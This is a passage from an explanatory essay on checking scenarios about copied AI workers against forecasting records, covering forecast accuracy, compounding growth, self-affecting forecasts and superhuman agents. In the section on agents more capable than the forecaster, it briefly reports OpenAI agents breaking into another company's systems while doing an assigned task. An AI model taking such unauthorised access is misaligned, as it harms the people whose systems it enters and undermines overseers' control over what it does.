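1. Decide whether the author means the scenario as a forecast, a convenient starting point or an illustration of one possible route. Only a forecast needs likely premises.
2. Write down the premises, including those about law and about which technology comes first. Give each a rough probability.
3. Note which premises each claim needs, and group the claims that would fail together. Caplan's assumption about docility affects clans and personal identity, but not the cost of training.
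4. Multiply probabilities along a chain of reasoning. Score separate claims separately.
5. Replace a doubtful premise with its closest rival and see what changes. For instance, replace workers who need sleep with workers that don't.
6. Check the numbers against each other, especially speeds, distances, costs and dates.
7. Ask whether the technology would soon undermine the premises, as better ways to edit minds might do for ems.
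8. Where an exact figure rests on little evidence, keep only the direction of the effect. "Growth speeds up" needs less support than "the economy doubles every month".
9. Write a second scenario with the same premises and a different ending. If it is just as convincing, the premises don't determine the outcome.

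## Test the reasoning against forecasting records

A scenario can pass every item on a checklist and still be wrong. We can also judge how far to trust forecasts about copied workers by looking at how well people have forecast similar questions. Forecasts about AI now have a track record, though mostly on questions about technology and money.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares AI forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have a record of predicting world events unusually well, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done quite well.

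| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average forecaster | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks of three hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
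| AI help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| $90 billion in combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A solution to a major open maths problem by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 | September 2026 |

These six misses are not independent evidence. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many others may have done the same, in which case most of the misses in the table are the same mistake. Anyone who always predicts rapid change will also look accurate in a period when change speeds up.

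Company leaders look worse when someone scores their boldest statements. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, one as a hit and four as misses. Three of the misses were predictions by company leaders, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones. A hit-or-miss score also can't distinguish a prediction that comes true a year late from one that never does.

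Forecasters as a group do reasonably well on most subjects. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but there was systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. AI progress seems to be an exception. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters this summer gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. In September, OpenAI's agents produced their proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems, and another model verified it in Lean.

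The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and has asked them about a system close to the AI in the running example. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can outperform a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of a person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a one in four chance of it happening by 2039.

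Such panels have expected progress to be slower than it was, so we should probably move those dates somewhat earlier. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. But nobody knows how much an error of a few months on a software test should change a forecast about every office job in 2050.

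### Predicting abilities and predicting effects

One group did foresee the progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, most with some experience in AI, on forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecasts were also close on a machine-learning research test, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

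The same people did much worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Because the first forecast was too low and the second too high, a simple rule such as "expect more than the forecasters do" would have improved one and made the other worse.

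Economists have forecast larger effects, but few of those forecasts have come due. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels of AI ability in 2030 and asked respondents what the US economy would look like under each. In the "rapid" case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which goes well beyond remote work. The economists gave this case a 14% chance on average.

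Even in the rapid case, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% overall. The median AI expert expected 5.3%. The economists thought 55% of adults would be working or looking for work by 2050, down from about 62%, and that workers' share of income would fall from 55% to 45%. They were very uncertain, with a typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s of 1% to 7%. The fast simulation by Jones and Tonetti, in which growth approaches 10% by 2040, is above that range.

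Karger and colleagues also found that the economists' disagreement came mostly from different views about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views about how capable AI would become. Better forecasts of AI progress are therefore unlikely to settle the economic question. However, the respondents may have pictured the rapid case differently, and only a small fraction of the experts invited took part.

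The economists and other forecasters who expected no large effect on output or employment by 2026 have been right so far, as Todd acknowledges. But a forecast of little change in the near term is correct in most years, so making one takes little skill.

Success at predicting benchmarks or revenue is weak evidence that someone can predict how institutions will change. Benchmarks have a fixed scale and new results every few months, so forecasters can extrapolate the trend and quickly find out whether they were wrong. Contract law may change only once in a generation, after debate among people who don't yet know about the problem.

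### What long-range forecasts can teach

Many of the effects in the earlier sections would take ten years or more, and there is little evidence about how accurate forecasts are over that long. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of at least ten years that he could score, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check.

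Even precise forecasts often came without probabilities or a simple alternative for comparison, such as extending the existing trend. Someone who is right half the time has done badly if they were 90% confident, but may have done very well if the questions were hard. Muehlhauser also found that nobody connected with the most famous long-range studies seemed to have checked them later.

Reviewers who have scored futurists' predictions reached very different results. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) commissioned a review of predictions that three science-fiction writers had made in their non-fiction, looking 30 or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. The programmer Dan Luu gave well-known futurists much lower scores: 7% for Ray Kurzweil, 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. Luu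 says his figure for Kurzweil comes from the same list of predictions that Kurzweil's admirers cited when they claimed 86%.

The percentages aren't comparable, because some predictions were harder than others and some reviewers were stricter. Luu's explanation of why forecasters failed is more useful than his scores. The worst forecasters applied one big idea to everything and didn't study their past mistakes, while the better ones knew a subject in depth.

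*Futurism's Track Record* gives the impression, based on wide reading rather than a count, that past futurists judged fairly well what would become technically possible but showed little ability to predict the social consequences or which products people would want. One reader gives the example of airships, which people expected to capture cities and sink navies but which turned out to be too fragile and dangerous. The impression fits the results for 2025, and the distinction between technical and social predictions is especially relevant to copied workers.

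The best evidence on political forecasting comes from questions chosen to be answerable. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that rarely change, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. It would have been hard to say in advance which of these questions expertise would help with.

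We can't yet use short-term accuracy to tell whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts about major risks to humanity that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.

### Small errors in growth become large ones

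Some limits on prediction would remain even if forecasters had a better record. One is that differences between estimated growth rates compound. The earlier estimates of growth in the world's capacity to run AI were 3.4-fold and 4.6-fold a year, for slightly different measures. The gap between those rates produces a 4.5-fold difference in capacity after five years and a 20-fold difference after ten.

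If the company with a million copies keeps the same share of the world's capacity, after five years it could run about 450 million copies at the lower rate and 2.1 billion at the higher one. After ten years it could run 206 billion and 4.2 trillion, which is a good reason to doubt that either rate could last that long.

The error is much smaller if we forecast dates. At the higher rate, the company reaches 450 million copies after four years instead of five. When something grows exponentially, it is therefore often safer to forecast when it will pass a threshold than how large it will be in a given year. The exception is when it stops growing first, because it may then never reach the threshold.

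Luu describes a forecast by Kurzweil that got both the starting rate and the shape of the curve wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States it was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually, and the rise wasn't accelerating.

### People respond to forecasts

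Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about jobs may affect what it predicts. If students hear that AI will soon do the work of accountants, fewer may train as accountants, and those who remain could earn more for a while. Investors who expect huge demand for copies of AI systems may build the data centres that make those copies cheap.

*Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) gives an example from finance. Most big banks predicted a recession for 2023, and savers held a record amount in money-market funds. The recession never came, and those savers missed a 24% rise in shares. This shows that people act on forecasts, but not that their caution prevented the recession.

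When people respond to a forecast, it can be hard to publish an accurate number. Suppose that without any warning, there would be an 80% chance of copies causing a serious fraud within five years, and that every ten points in the published forecast prompt enough precautions to lower the real chance by five points. Publishing a forecast of 80% would then lower the real chance to 40%. Only a forecast of about 53% would still be accurate after people responded to it.

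With a sharper response, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once the government acts on it. If the chance is 80% without a ban and 10% with one, and the government bans the copies whenever the forecast is above 50%, then any forecast above 50% is too high and any other forecast is too low. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two forecasts, one for a world with the ban and one for a world without it. If a single forecast fails, we can't tell whether it was a bad forecast or a useful one that prompted the ban.

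### New institutions have no base rate

Good forecasters usually start from a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Before the 2026 World Cup, a statistical model by the company Opta ranked four teams as the most likely semi-finalists, and all four reached the semi-finals. As Mouynes points out, the model could draw on past results and players' performances. Tetlock and colleagues could likewise ask about borders and nuclear weapons because there are many countries and a long history of both.

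There is no such history for the A-corp, a proposed type of company that AIs would run and people would own. A forecaster could compare it with earlier new forms of company, the licensing of self-driving cars or the extension of rights to new groups. Each comparison suggests a different speed and chance of success, and we have no data showing which is closest.

Parts of the question may still have base rates. We can count how often a legislature passes a bill within two years of its introduction, or how long appeals take. These counts help us estimate the date of an A-corp law once someone has proposed one, but they help much less in predicting whether the A-corps would behave as their designers hope.

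### Agents more capable than the forecaster

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that people can't foresee what will happen after minds much more intelligent than their own arrive. He knew the problem from writing novels, because an author can't work out what a far cleverer character would think of. A forecaster who could always predict which option such a mind would choose would be just as good at choosing.

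Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, narrowed this argument. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's next move but can predict that the champion will win. We can calculate from ratings alone that a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points.

Suppose the million copies reduce their clients' tax bills better than any human lawyer could. We could predict that the bills would fall, but not which loophole the copies would find, so a legislature couldn't reliably close it in advance. It could still plan for the lost revenue, or tax something hard to hide, such as land.

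To make this kind of prediction, we have to know what the agent is trying to achieve and that it can win. We know both in chess, but we may not with AI. Training doesn't guarantee that we know an agent's goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems were very capable, but anyone who predicted that they would succeed at their assigned task would have missed the break-in. Obstacles can also defeat a capable agent. A chess champion who starts without a queen may lose, and a brilliant legal argument may fail before a judge who refuses to hear it. When we know neither the goal nor the obstacles, we may only be able to defend a lower bound on what the agent could do.

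### Turn claims about copies into forecasts

Forecasters can still make predictions about copied workers, but these limits affect how to write them. Mouynes graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from 15 institutions and found that only 16% named the event that later moved markets. Just three explained how it would affect an investor. She recommends saying what will happen, under what condition and by what date, with a probability if the evidence supports one.

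The table does this for two claims from earlier sections. The thresholds are illustrative, and another author could reasonably choose different ones.

| | Pay | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Vague claim | Copies will drive down bookkeepers' wages | The law will have to decide who answers for a copy |
| Condition | By the end of 2028, an AI completes 90% of a random sample of real bookkeeping jobs to a professional's standard, without human help and at under half the cost | By the end of 2028, a company reports running at least 100,000 AI agents at once on paid work for clients |
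| Date | End of 2031 | End of 2031 |
| Observable | Bookkeepers' median hourly pay in the United States, relative to that of all workers, is at least 10% below its 2028 level | A final judgment or new statute in the US, the UK or an EU country says who must pay for a loss caused by a copy that another AI agent started |
| Early indicators | Job adverts, chip rents, prices for bookkeeping | Lawsuits, insurers' exclusions, draft bills |

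If the condition isn't met, the forecast is void. The wording will still leave some doubtful cases, such as a judgment that mentions copies only in passing, and the forecasters can name a small panel in advance to decide these. They should also choose a simple rival forecast, such as that relative pay will continue its trend from the previous ten years.

Writing the claim down this way makes clear some choices that were left unstated in the vague version. Karger and colleagues cite research which found that employment in the industries most exposed to AI has lagged since late 2022, while wages there have not fallen. Copies could therefore take over much of the bookkeeping without passing the wage test, if firms dismissed junior staff and kept the best-paid ones, so employment needs a separate forecast. Similarly, the legal claim could fail even if disputes about copies were common, because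 they might all be settled privately.

**Forecasters can compare several models.** Suppose the fall in bookkeepers' pay has an 80% chance under Hanson's wage rule, a 30% chance if chips stay scarce, and a 10% chance if firms adopt AI slowly. Someone who finds the three equally plausible should estimate 40%, the average. The range matters more than the average here because it shows that the forecast depends on chip supply and the speed of adoption.

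**Early indicators can help choose between the models.** Suppose the chance that job adverts for bookkeepers fall by a fifth in the year after the AI passes its test is 70% under the wage rule, 30% with scarce chips and 10% with slow adoption. If the adverts fall that much, the wage rule becomes more plausible and the combined wage forecast rises from 40% to 60%; otherwise it drops to 28%. In both cases, only the weight given to each model changes, and each model's own wage forecast stays the same.

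**Judging a forecaster takes many questions.** A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 40% forecast that pay will fall scores 0.36 if it falls and 0.16 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. One result can't show whether a forecaster is any good, but 50 might. Mouynes makes the same point about a lecturer who became famous for predicting a war between the United States and Iran, but who had made hundreds of other predictions, most of them unresolved or wrong.

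AI could make it easier to ask that many questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. Conditional questions like the two in the table are harder for AI. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them about a year ago, and that experts think AI systems still trail the best human forecasters.

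Even a correct conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. After the AI passes its test, bookkeepers' pay might fall because a change in tax law made bookkeeping simpler. Comparing their pay with everyone else's removes the effect of a general recession, but not of the tax change. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows, which they can't do with a real labour market.

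Some decisions don't need an accurate forecast. A rule that every AI agent doing paid work must have an identifiable owner would be useful whether or not bookkeepers' pay falls, and whether the copies do the work of 100,000 people or three million. But closing half of a country's accountancy courses makes sense only if the pessimistic forecast is right, and it would take years to undo. The ownership rule has drawbacks too, especially for small firms, so a government should check that it is worth having even if few copies ever run. When no option works acceptably in every case, a government can start with a reversible one and decide beforehand which indicators would make it change course.
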